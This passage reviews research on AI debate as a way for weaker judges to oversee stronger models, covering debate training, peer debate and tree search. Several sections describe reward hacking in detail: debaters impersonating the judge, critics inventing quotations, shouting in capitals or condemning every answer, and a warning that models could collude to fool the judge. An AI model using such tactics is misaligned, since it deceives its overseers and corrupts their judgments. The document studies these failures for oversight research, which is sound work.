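Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but it is a promising hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The judges that benefited also ended up within 3 points of the critic's score, so a developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly and get almost the same result. The judge is useful mainly when the critic might be wrong or dishonest, so checking the critic matters more than these scores suggest.

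The two conditions fit much of the earlier evidence. Hiding a story from the judge guarantees that the debaters know more, and a program checks the quotations, so even an unskilled judge can rely on them. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself without hidden information, the debaters had no advantage over the judge. Gemma 7B judged much stronger debaters but was probably too weak to assess their arguments. The people in the October 2026 study knew little about the subjects and could follow a short argument, while most of the AI judges already knew the facts.

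Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or reduced it. They suspected that weak judges had replaced the debaters' good reasoning with worse reasoning of their own.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a sample of the intended task before relying on debate. This is easy for code and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. For research proposals or long-term plans, where a weak judge most needs help, developers would first have to find enough cases with answers they trust.

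## Experiments that train models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict serving as a reward. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each token. In the main experiments of 2026, one model played both debaters, and training repeated these steps:

1. The training program gives the model a problem and asks for a solution. In this role, the model is Alice.
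2. The program shows the same model the problem and Alice's solution and asks for a critique. In this role, the model is Bob.
3. A judge, usually a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's solution is right. Alice receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 that rises with the judge's support for her, and Bob receives $1 - r$.
4. The program compares the rewards of several solutions or critiques for the same problem. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write messages like the successful ones and less likely to write messages like the others.
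5. The program continues with new problems. The judge's weights stay the same throughout.

Researchers call this self-play because the model trains against itself. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* would accept even a Bob who lies, as long as his attacks make her answers more reliable.

The weakness of this loop is that it rewards the judge's approval as a proxy for a right answer. If impressing the judge is easier than solving the problem, the model learns to impress the judge, which is called reward hacking. Typically, the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, and developers can't detect this without an answer key.

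### A first success with hidden stories

In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained models to debate but found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to find one, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a version of Llama 3 8B to debate questions about the QuALITY stories, which the judge again could not read. The program assigned each debater a right or wrong answer, so the experiment tested whether training helps the judge, not whether it improves the model's own answers.

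The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then practised against itself. At each of its two turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward $r$ for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater across all the endings that followed from it. The program converted the rewards of two alternatives, $y_0$ and $y_1$, into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first:

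$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(r(y_0) - r(y_1))}}.$$

Arnesen and colleagues used $\gamma = 7$ for debate, so rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 80%. Two nearly equal rewards give a target close to 50%, so the pair has little effect on the model.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate transcripts. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between fully trained models, although their training did not reward them for making the judge accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

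After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while 98% of what the trained consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned, in part, what works on one particular judge.

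Rebuttal contributed little, however. When the judge read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Verdicts were just as accurate in single-turn debates, where neither debater could reply. In this setting, training mainly taught the debaters to supply more evidence.

### Training on mathematics with a frozen judge

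In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate training without hidden information. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on rewards that another model assigns.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. Both versions trained without the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. A third version replaced the judge with the answer key, to show roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards.

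To detect reward hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. If Alice then learns to persuade the judge to accept 68 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.25, but her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93 even though she still solves only 70 problems.

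In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked and then declined. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Stays level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stays level |

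Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with the answer key. This is a gain of only 2.1 points, based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this overstates the certainty because their calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

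The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and will probably train past that point. The model also keeps the gain when it works alone, since these figures measure Alice's first solution, before any critique. The method requires more training, though, because half of each batch trained Bob and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

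The baseline transcripts show that Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

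With Bob present, Alice didn't develop the impersonation trick, though she still took shortcuts. Bob pointed out steps she had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended only on the judge ruling against Alice. Prompting him instead to make the strongest case against her led to the same behaviour.

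Rewards also overrode instructions in a more helpful way. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but rose during training to a similar peak. This is a mild test of whether debate can correct a badly behaved model, since a model may drop an instruction more easily than a goal it learned in earlier training.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Preliminary debates against a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline. This suggests that Bob has to improve along with Alice, but Gould and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this. They simulated training by selecting the most persuasive of several messages, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic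 added little.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob can also hack the judge. In DeepMind's early runs, his critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. In the final experiments, DeepMind therefore penalised him for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. He still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic error.

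Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in another experiment with the same basic design. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, and they improved more with debate than when the judge read the solution alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the version with a rebuttal, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final message, when the other side could no longer reply.

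Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Alice usually loses either way, but her average reward is still 0.15 higher for a right solution. Training favours right solutions as long as that difference remains.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
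|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the trained model |
| Problems | Mathematics with room for improvement | Mathematics the model could mostly solve already |
| Reasoning | Not artificially shortened | Limited to 768 tokens |
| Judge's reliability with debate | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Falls as the critic learns |

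The DeepMind researchers attribute the different outcomes partly to the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells and colleagues shortened the model's reasoning because it would otherwise have solved nearly every problem. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so empty attacks may be its best way to earn rewards. But DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit, so the limit may matter as much as the difficulty. No experiment has varied the two separately, and Wells and colleagues ran each version only once in their main comparison.

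A protocol with stronger theoretical guarantees can still have this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a prover-estimator game, which theorists had proposed to deal with arguments that contain hidden errors. They matched the rewards closely to the theory and used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, but the theory's assumptions did not hold. The proofs require agents to respond almost optimally to their incentives, and a model with limited capacity and noisy rewards may never learn to do so.

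### Judges much weaker than the model

The purpose of debate training is to supervise models that are far more capable than their judges, but the gap in ability in these experiments was small. DeepMind's judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, slightly more than the model it was judging could solve before training. The judge could therefore often check Alice's answer by solving the problem itself, which a person could not do when supervising research that no human could have produced.

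To widen the gap, the researchers switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it much easier to fool. When the judge saw Alice's solution and one critique from Bob, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to Bob had made no difference with the normal judge, but with this one it made the verdicts more reliable. It also brought Alice's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

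This is encouraging, because the extra turn used the debaters' abilities to make up for the judge's limitations. But a Gemini model that can't think at length still has all its knowledge, and it shares much of its design and training data with the debaters, so we can't infer from this result how a judge would cope with ideas it can't understand at all. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debate without training, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

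Another test suggests that judges can limit how well debate training works even when a debater has the correct answers. The DeepMind researchers gave Bob the answer key and trained him while keeping Alice fixed. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

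The experiments also relied on problems with one checkable answer, because the hacking could not have been measured without one. On a question of taste or strategy, a judge has no final number to check and may find it harder to tell flattery from a good argument. The method also assumes that both debaters try to win. The DeepMind researchers warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they recommend starting debate training before a model would do this.

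### Training for peer debate

Peer debate needs no judge during training because the target can be the group's majority answer, or an answer key if there is one. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the majority answer as the target when finetuning (further training) an existing model on transcripts of its own debates.

They started with three copies of a model, had them debate 500 problems and took the final vote as the right answer. They then trained two sets of specialists:

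- Generators write the first answers. Each one trained only on its own first answers that matched the final vote, so that the three would keep different styles of reasoning.
- Critics revise the answers in later rounds. They trained on debates in which an agent had ended with the majority answer, including some where it had started with a different one. This mixture was meant to teach them both when to change an answer and when to keep it.

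A control version trained only one model on the debates. The table shows that model's accuracy on competition mathematics before and after training, both working alone and debating copies of itself. The last column shows the accuracy of the full group of specialists.

| Model | Alone: before → after | Debate: before → after | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% → 48.9% | 55.7% → 56.8% | 60.6% |
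| Phi-3 | 45.6% → 50.2% | 53.4% → 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8% → 48.8% | 51.6% → 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% → 17.2% | 18.2% → 19.2% | 22.5% |

A single trained model answering alone keeps only a small part of the specialists' advantage. It gains 0.6 to 4.6 points, with standard errors of about 2 points on most of these figures, and in every case it does worse than an untrained group that debates. Results varied more on grade-school mathematics, where, working alone, Mistral improved from 35.6% to 51.2% and Llama from 75.0% to 81.6%, but GPT-3.5 didn't improve. These gains might not require debate either, since the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the results of a simple vote and then tested alone.

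Repeating the whole procedure for five cycles raised the group of Phi-3 specialists from 58.8% to 66.0%. The single model stopped improving after one cycle and then got worse, as its answers became more alike. Using specialists requires the developer to store and run several finetuned models, which took 120 to 240 gigabytes of GPU memory. Because the majority answer is the training target, every specialist also learns any mistake the group agrees on.

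Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained a single model for both jobs and used an answer key. Their starting point was Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which debate leaves average accuracy unchanged because agents only add up one another's answers. They let each agent also add some weight of its own after examining the arguments. Let $p_t$ be its probability of being right after round $t$, $S_t$ its total weight, $m$ the weight it adds from its own examination and $n$ the number of replies it counts. If $b_t$ is the part of $m$ that it expects to put on the right answer, then

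$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = p_t + \frac{b_t - m\,p_t}{S_t + m + n}.$$

The agent improves if its examination favours the right answer more than its existing beliefs do. In the earlier example, five agents each had a total weight of 5 and were right with probability 0.6. If each now adds a weight of 2 and puts 80% of it on the right answer, expected accuracy rises to 0.633 after one exchange and 0.651 after two. Each exchange helps less than the one before because the accumulated weight makes beliefs harder to move, and the agents' errors also become more alike. This would explain why accuracy often peaks early in debates.

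To train this skill, the program had the model write eight answers to a problem and discarded the problem if they were all right or all wrong. It then put two of the answers into a new prompt and asked the model to weigh them and answer again. In one version it chose the two at random. In the other it used the two most common answers, in random order so that the model couldn't just learn to pick the first. Both the original and the second answers earned a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the program compared each reward with the others in its group:

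$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $A = -0.58$, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common failure does.

Liu and colleagues applied this to three Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with models trained only to answer alone. They report that the new training improved both the group's accuracy in debate and a single model's accuracy without debate. One might expect the single-model gain, since half of the method is ordinary practice at solving problems. The second answers also add four to eight training examples per problem, so the comparison model would need the same amount of extra practice before any gain could be credited to the debate format itself.

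*Latent Agents* (2026) trains one model to do internally what a group of debaters did in separate messages. If that works, a developer needs to run the debate only during training, instead of for every question. But the initial answers may no longer be independent, because when a single model considers several positions in one reply, the first position can influence the others. A fair test should therefore compare this model with the same model trained on its own majority votes, with both using the same number of tokens to answer.

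## Experiments that combine debate with tree search

Training changes how a model argues in every debate. A debater can also plan for a single debate by considering several arguments and the opponent's possible replies before choosing one. Khan and colleagues looked only one move ahead when they picked the most persuasive of 16 sampled arguments. An argument that sounds strong on its own may be a poor choice if the opponent has a good answer to it.

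To plan further ahead, a debater needs a strategy, which is a plan for several turns that depends on how the opponent replies. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the captain in a story knew that the ship was damaged before it sailed. One plans to quote the mechanic's warning. If her opponent objects that the captain wasn't in the room, she will quote a later passage in which the captain mentions the warning. If he objects that the warning was about another ship, she will quote the line that names the ship. A fixed list of quotations wouldn't be a strategy, because it wouldn't depend on his replies.

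Light, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Strategist*, define the best strategy for player $i$ as

$$\sigma_i^* = \arg\max_{\sigma_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\sigma_i,\, \phi_{-i})}\left[\sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} R_i(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the player's strategy, $\phi_{-i}$ describes how the other players behave, $\tau$ is one complete game, and $R_i(s,a)$ is the player's reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. The best strategy depends on $\phi_{-i}$, so a planner has to assume something about the opponents, usually that they play well. A plan that works only against weak replies fails when the opponent finds a stronger one.

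### How Monte Carlo tree search works

If a debater considers five arguments at each of six turns, there are already $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible transcripts. Monte Carlo tree search examines only some of them and concentrates on the most promising. It builds a tree in which each branch is a move and each node is the position after that move. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe four steps, which the program repeats until it has used up its budget:

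1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree, preferring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds new moves, which a language model can suggest.
3. Simulation: it plays on from a new position to the end and records the result. In a debate, the result could be the judge's probability for the debater's answer. Some versions skip this step and have a model estimate the result directly.
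4. Backing up the result: it updates the average result and the number of trials for every move on the path it followed.

*SYMPHONY* (2026) gives the standard selection formula. The program chooses the move $a$ with the highest score

$$\text{UCT}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}},$$

where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the move's average result so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $N$ is the number of trials from the current position. The constant $c$ controls how much the program favours moves it has rarely tried.

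Suppose the debater in the ship example is choosing between argument A, the mechanic's warning, and argument B, an entry in the captain's log. After 20 trials, A has 12 trials with a mean of 0.55, and B has 8 trials with a mean of 0.50. With $c = 1.4$, the scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.55 + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{12}} = 1.25, \qquad \text{B: } 0.50 + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{8}} = 1.36.$$

A has the better average, but the program tries B next because it has tried B fewer times. If the next two trials of B both end with a probability of 0.3, B's mean falls to 0.46 and its score to 1.24. A's score is then 1.26, so the program returns to A.

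On the opponent's turns, the program selects moves that are good for the opponent. As it finds better replies to an argument, that argument's average score falls. When the trials run out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

Tree search takes many model calls in a debate between language models. If each trial requires a new argument, three further speeches and a verdict, choosing a single speech with 20 trials takes 100 calls. The search also can't find an argument that the model never generates.

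Some researchers use tree search to choose what the debaters say or do. Others use debate inside a search for something else, such as a software repair, to score the options or decide where to start. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes further variants, including systems in which several models search separately and pool what they find.

### Using search to choose a debater's moves

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, with images instead of language. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to four or six in total. They could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit and couldn't misreport them.

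The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search ran 10,000 trials and consulted the judge at the end of each. If a digit has 100 usable pixels, there are about 860 billion ways to reveal six of them in order, so the search covered only a tiny share. Its selection rule came from a Go-playing program and used a different exploration term,

$$U(s,a) = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

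where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried pixel $a$ in position $s$. $P$ is normally a trained model's guess about which moves are promising, but here it was the same for every pixel.

Irving and colleagues tested two sets of rules. Under the looser rules, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the dishonest debater won if the judge chose any wrong one. Under the stricter rules, the dishonest debater had to name a digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two claims. The program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest debater had to win all nine.

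| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, about half of the 29.5-point gain came from replacing random pixels with chosen ones, and the other half from making the liar commit to one wrong digit. The search budget per move was the same with and without this commitment, so the second half of the gain came from the debate's design. A debater who has to defend a particular claim can't switch to whichever digit fits the pixels. Alice's subtotals had the same effect in the prime-counting debate.

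The experiment shows that this judge could usually identify the right answer even when an equally capable search was selecting pixels to mislead it. An honest search would probably do better without an opponent choosing misleading pixels, but the experiment doesn't test this, and the judge isn't supposed to be told in advance which debater is honest.

Spoken arguments are harder to search because no rule says who has won. For TreeDebater, which competes in timed debates on motions with no right answer, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, had a model prepare a "rehearsal tree" before the debate. Each main claim is the root of a tree, its branches are possible counterarguments, and their branches are possible replies. Two scoring models rate how strongly each argument attacks the one before it and supports the one before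 that. These ratings give the argument's own strength $f_0$. The program then looks $k$ steps ahead:

$$f_k(x) = f_0(x) - \gamma \max_{y \,\in\, \text{replies to } x} f_{k-1}(y).$$

The formula assumes that the opponent chooses the strongest reply, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps because a debater may not respond to every point. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, the program builds the whole tree to a fixed depth without random trials.

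Suppose a claim has a strength of 0.8, objection 1 has a strength of 0.6, objection 2 has a strength of 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.8$. If the debater looks one step ahead, objection 1 is the stronger objection, and the claim is worth $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. Now suppose objection 1 has a reply of strength 0.7 and objection 2 has no useful reply. If the debater looks far enough ahead to include that reply, objection 1 is worth only $0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.04$. The debater should then prepare for objection 2 instead, and the claim is worth $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$.

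During the debate, a second tree records which points each side has made and which are still unanswered. A language model uses both trees to write the speech, then revises it after comments from a simulated audience. Another program estimates how long the speech will take to deliver, and the model adjusts the speech's length accordingly.

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, a system of four cooperating agents. When people compared two versions of the same speech, TreeDebater won 27 comparisons, tied 16 and lost 17 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and won 33, tied 20 and lost 13 with DeepSeek-V3. In full debates with Gemini, 46% of listeners' votes moved towards TreeDebater and 13% towards its opponent. With DeepSeek, 40% moved towards TreeDebater and 30% towards its opponent, and listeners rated TreeDebater's rebuttals and closing speeches as slightly less persuasive than its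 opponent's. The full debates covered only four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek, each debated twice before three listeners.

The trees may not be the main reason for these wins. Agent4Debate regularly exceeded the time limit, especially in closing speeches, and the organisers cut off the excess. TreeDebater had a tool to keep its speeches within the limit. When Wang and colleagues removed the trees, they measured only the types of argument the system used, which became less varied without the record of the debate, and not whether it won less often. The comparison with Agent4Debate measured persuasion, and a system that plans persuasive speeches for either side of a motion doesn't necessarily help listeners find the truth.

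The strongest evidence for planning against opponents comes from games, where the rules determine the winner. Light and colleagues used the Game of Pure Strategy, in which two players simultaneously bid cards to win prizes, and Avalon. In Avalon, players with hidden roles discuss and vote on who should go on a quest, and a secret minority tries to make the quests fail.

In their system, Strategist, a language model doesn't choose each move directly. It writes a short computer program that estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position, and Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. The system then improves the program through practice:

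1. Strategist plays games against itself and finds positions where the program's estimate differed most from what happened.
2. The language model reads a description of these positions and suggests improvements, which go into a queue.
3. The system picks one suggestion with a selection formula like the one above, so it reuses ideas that have worked but also tries new ones.
4. The model revises the program, and the new version plays against the best earlier ones.

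In Avalon, strategies developed by practising against varied opponents won 88% of their games, compared with 62% for strategies developed against one fixed opponent and 37% for strategies revised after another language model's criticism. In the card game, more look-ahead improved play, and it helped the revised programs more than the original one.

Ten people played 30 games of Avalon, each time with five Strategist agents. The people won 36.7% of their games and the agents 33.3%, with standard errors of 8.9 and 6.1 points, so the experiment can't show which is better. The people rated Strategist as better at concealing its role but worse at reasoning and cooperation. Its votes were similar in every role, whereas people's votes tended to reveal their roles.

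In Light and colleagues' Avalon system, an agent prepares to speak by answering a list of questions, such as whom it suspects and how to cast doubt on that player without making an accusation. The system improves this list through practice, separately from the moves. It doesn't search over possible speeches because there are too many. These results therefore show that search helps a model choose moves in a game with clear rules, which is easier than choosing arguments for a judge.

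### Using debate to guide a search

In the other arrangement, the search explores possible actions, such as clicks on a website, and debate helps identify the ones worth pursuing. *EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of a classified-ads site, a discussion forum and a shop. The agent was GPT-4o, and an automatic check determined whether it had completed each task.

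The program scored a position by having one copy of GPT-4o argue that it was promising and another argue that it wasn't. A third copy read both arguments and chose a rating, which the program converted to a number between 0 and 1. In the version without debate, GPT-4o rated the position 20 times and the program averaged the ratings. Yu and colleagues also added reflection, in which the model wrote notes on its worst mistakes after a task and the program retrieved those notes for similar tasks.

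| Method | Classified ads | Forum | Shop | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 1× |
| Tree search | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 7.2–9.5× |
| Search and reflection | 40.2% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 7.3–7.6× |
| Search, reflection and debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 7.4–10.1× |

On average, tree search added 8.4 points, reflection 2.2 and debate 1.6, so most of the gain came from search. When Yu and colleagues removed search from the full system, its success rate over all tasks fell from 33.7% to 21.9%. Search also used many more tokens, but letting the agent take more steps without search didn't help. In a text-only test on the classified-ads site, an agent without search succeeded 22.2% of the time whether it could take 5 steps or 20.

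It is less clear that debate was worth the extra tokens. On the classified-ads site, debate barely changed the number of tokens, and the gain of 0.8 points was about two tasks out of 234. Debate used about a third more tokens on the forum and in the shop, where the gains were 3.5 and 0.4 points. Yu and colleagues found that exploring more positions also raises the success rate, so a fair test would have given the search without debate as many tokens.

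Debate helped most on difficult tasks. It raised success from 19.9% to 23.6% on tasks that would take a person ten or more steps, but lowered it from 50.7% to 49.3% on tasks that would take three or fewer. Yu and colleagues suggest that on easy tasks the debate led the agent to give weight to problems that didn't exist. An agent assigned to argue that a position is bad will produce reasons even when the position is fine.

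Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, used debate only after the search had finished. Their system repairs real faults in open-source software. The search explores sequences of actions such as finding a file, planning a change and editing code. A language model scores each position and explains its score, and the program can pass this explanation to the agent when it returns to an earlier position. The program adjusts the standard selection score, $\text{UCT}(a)$, according to the depth $d$ in the tree:

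$$\text{UCT}(a) + \alpha\, e^{\beta(1-d)} - \gamma\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The first adjustment encourages the program to try many approaches early on, and the second discourages it from following any one too far.

In one repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent edited the code, ran some tests that passed and declared the job finished. The scoring model gave the position a low score because some cases remained untested. The program went back, and the agent used this feedback to write new tests. These failed, so the agent made further changes, which fixed the fault.

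Antoniades and colleagues tested five models on 300 faults. Search raised the average share repaired from 17.3% to 22.3%. They report a relative gain of 23%, but they seem to have divided the increase by the score with search. Relative to the agent without search, the average gain is about 30%.

The system ends with up to five finished repairs. Several agents argue for different ones, and a judge chooses. When at least one repair was right, the scoring model alone picked a right one 73% of the time, and debate picked one 84% of the time. The systems found a right repair within five attempts for an average of 25.5% of the faults. Choosing correctly in 73% of those cases would repair 18.6% of all faults, and choosing correctly in 84% would repair 21.4%, a difference of 2.8 points. More than half of the five-point gain may therefore have come from the final choice, though this is a rough estimate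 because the published figures aren't fully consistent.

Such a debate doesn't need a tree search, since it could also choose among five repairs from independent attempts. Antoniades and colleagues compared a search of up to 100 steps with a single run of the ordinary agent, so they can't show whether search finds better candidates than repeated attempts would.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Debate*, moved the debate to the beginning. Before repairing a fault, an engineer has to find the code that causes it, which may be far from where the problem appears. Their system works as follows:

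1. A program maps how the parts of the software depend on one another. From parts related to the fault report, it traces up to 20 chains of connected code that might explain the fault.
2. Agents rank six of these chains, and a vote selects one.
3. Five agents each propose a repair plan based on that chain. They read one another's plans, criticise them and revise their own.
4. Another agent combines the revised plans into a single one.
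5. Monte Carlo tree search starts from this plan and looks for a working repair.

A fault in Django, a tool for building websites, shows why the agents might disagree. Programmers could no longer replace one of Django's standard functions with their own version. One agent proposed changing the standard function. Another traced the problem to an earlier step, where Django overwrote the programmer's version without checking whether there was one. The second agent was right, and the fix was simply to add that check.

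Li and colleagues tested the system on 500 faults with DeepSeek-V3 and compared it with other systems that used the same model.

| System | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| SWE-Debate | 41.4% |
| SWE-Debate without the debate | 37.2% |
| SWE-Debate without the repair plan | 35.4% |
| SWE-Debate without multiple chains | 31.4% |
| SWE-Agent and OpenHands, no tree search | 38.8% |
| SWE-Search | 35.4% |

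Debate accounts for 4.2 percentage points, or 21 of the 500 faults. The multiple chains matter more, and they come mainly from the map of the software. Without debate, the system repaired fewer faults than two agents that don't use tree search. With debate, it led them by 13 faults, but that lead could be due to chance, and the systems didn't have equal budgets. Li and colleagues didn't test the debated plan without tree search, so the plan might have helped a simpler agent just as much.

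They also left out the testing environment because they couldn't get it to work. If their run of SWE-Search lacked it too, its score may have been lower as a result, because its search relies on test results to detect mistakes.

### A stronger search finds the judge's mistakes

All of these searches rely on a score that can be wrong. In the digit experiment, the judge's errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits when the pixels were random. When a search chose the pixels, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Debaters could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules contributed to this. An 8 has strokes that a 5 lacks, but the honest debater could show only pixels that were part of the digit, so it could not show that those strokes were missing.

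The dishonest search found such weaknesses without being instructed to look for them. It tried thousands of moves and kept those the judge scored highly, including some that scored highly only because the judge was wrong about them. This is called over-optimisation, where beyond some point a higher score no longer means a better result. It also happens in debate training when a model learns to impress the judge, but search can cause it without changing the model.

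Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse the problem for models that score unfinished solutions. They write the score as

$$\hat{V}(x) = V(x) + \beta(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $V$ is the true value of option $x$, $\beta$ is a systematic error and $\varepsilon$ is a random one. A search that picks the highest $\hat{V}$ favours options with large positive errors.

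Suppose a sound argument is better than every unsound one by twice the standard deviation of the judge's random error. A single unsound argument outscores it 8% of the time. With ten unsound arguments, at least one outscores it 34% of the time, and with a hundred, 68% of the time, even though the judge is equally accurate in all three cases. A wider search usually finds more sound arguments too, so it helps only if this benefit outweighs the extra chances for error.

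The risk also grows with each step. If the search has a 5% chance at each step of abandoning every good line of argument, the chance that it does so within ten steps is 40%. Joo and Klabjan show that keeping several options open at each step reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and they argue that the same applies to Monte Carlo tree search.

Asking the judge the same question many times averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as the belief that 91 is prime. An opponent that also searches is a better defence against systematic errors, because it can look for a reply that exposes them. This works only if such a reply exists and the judge understands it. In the digit experiment, the honest debater still lost on 11.1% of the images when the judge saw six pixels, even though its search was as strong as its opponent's.

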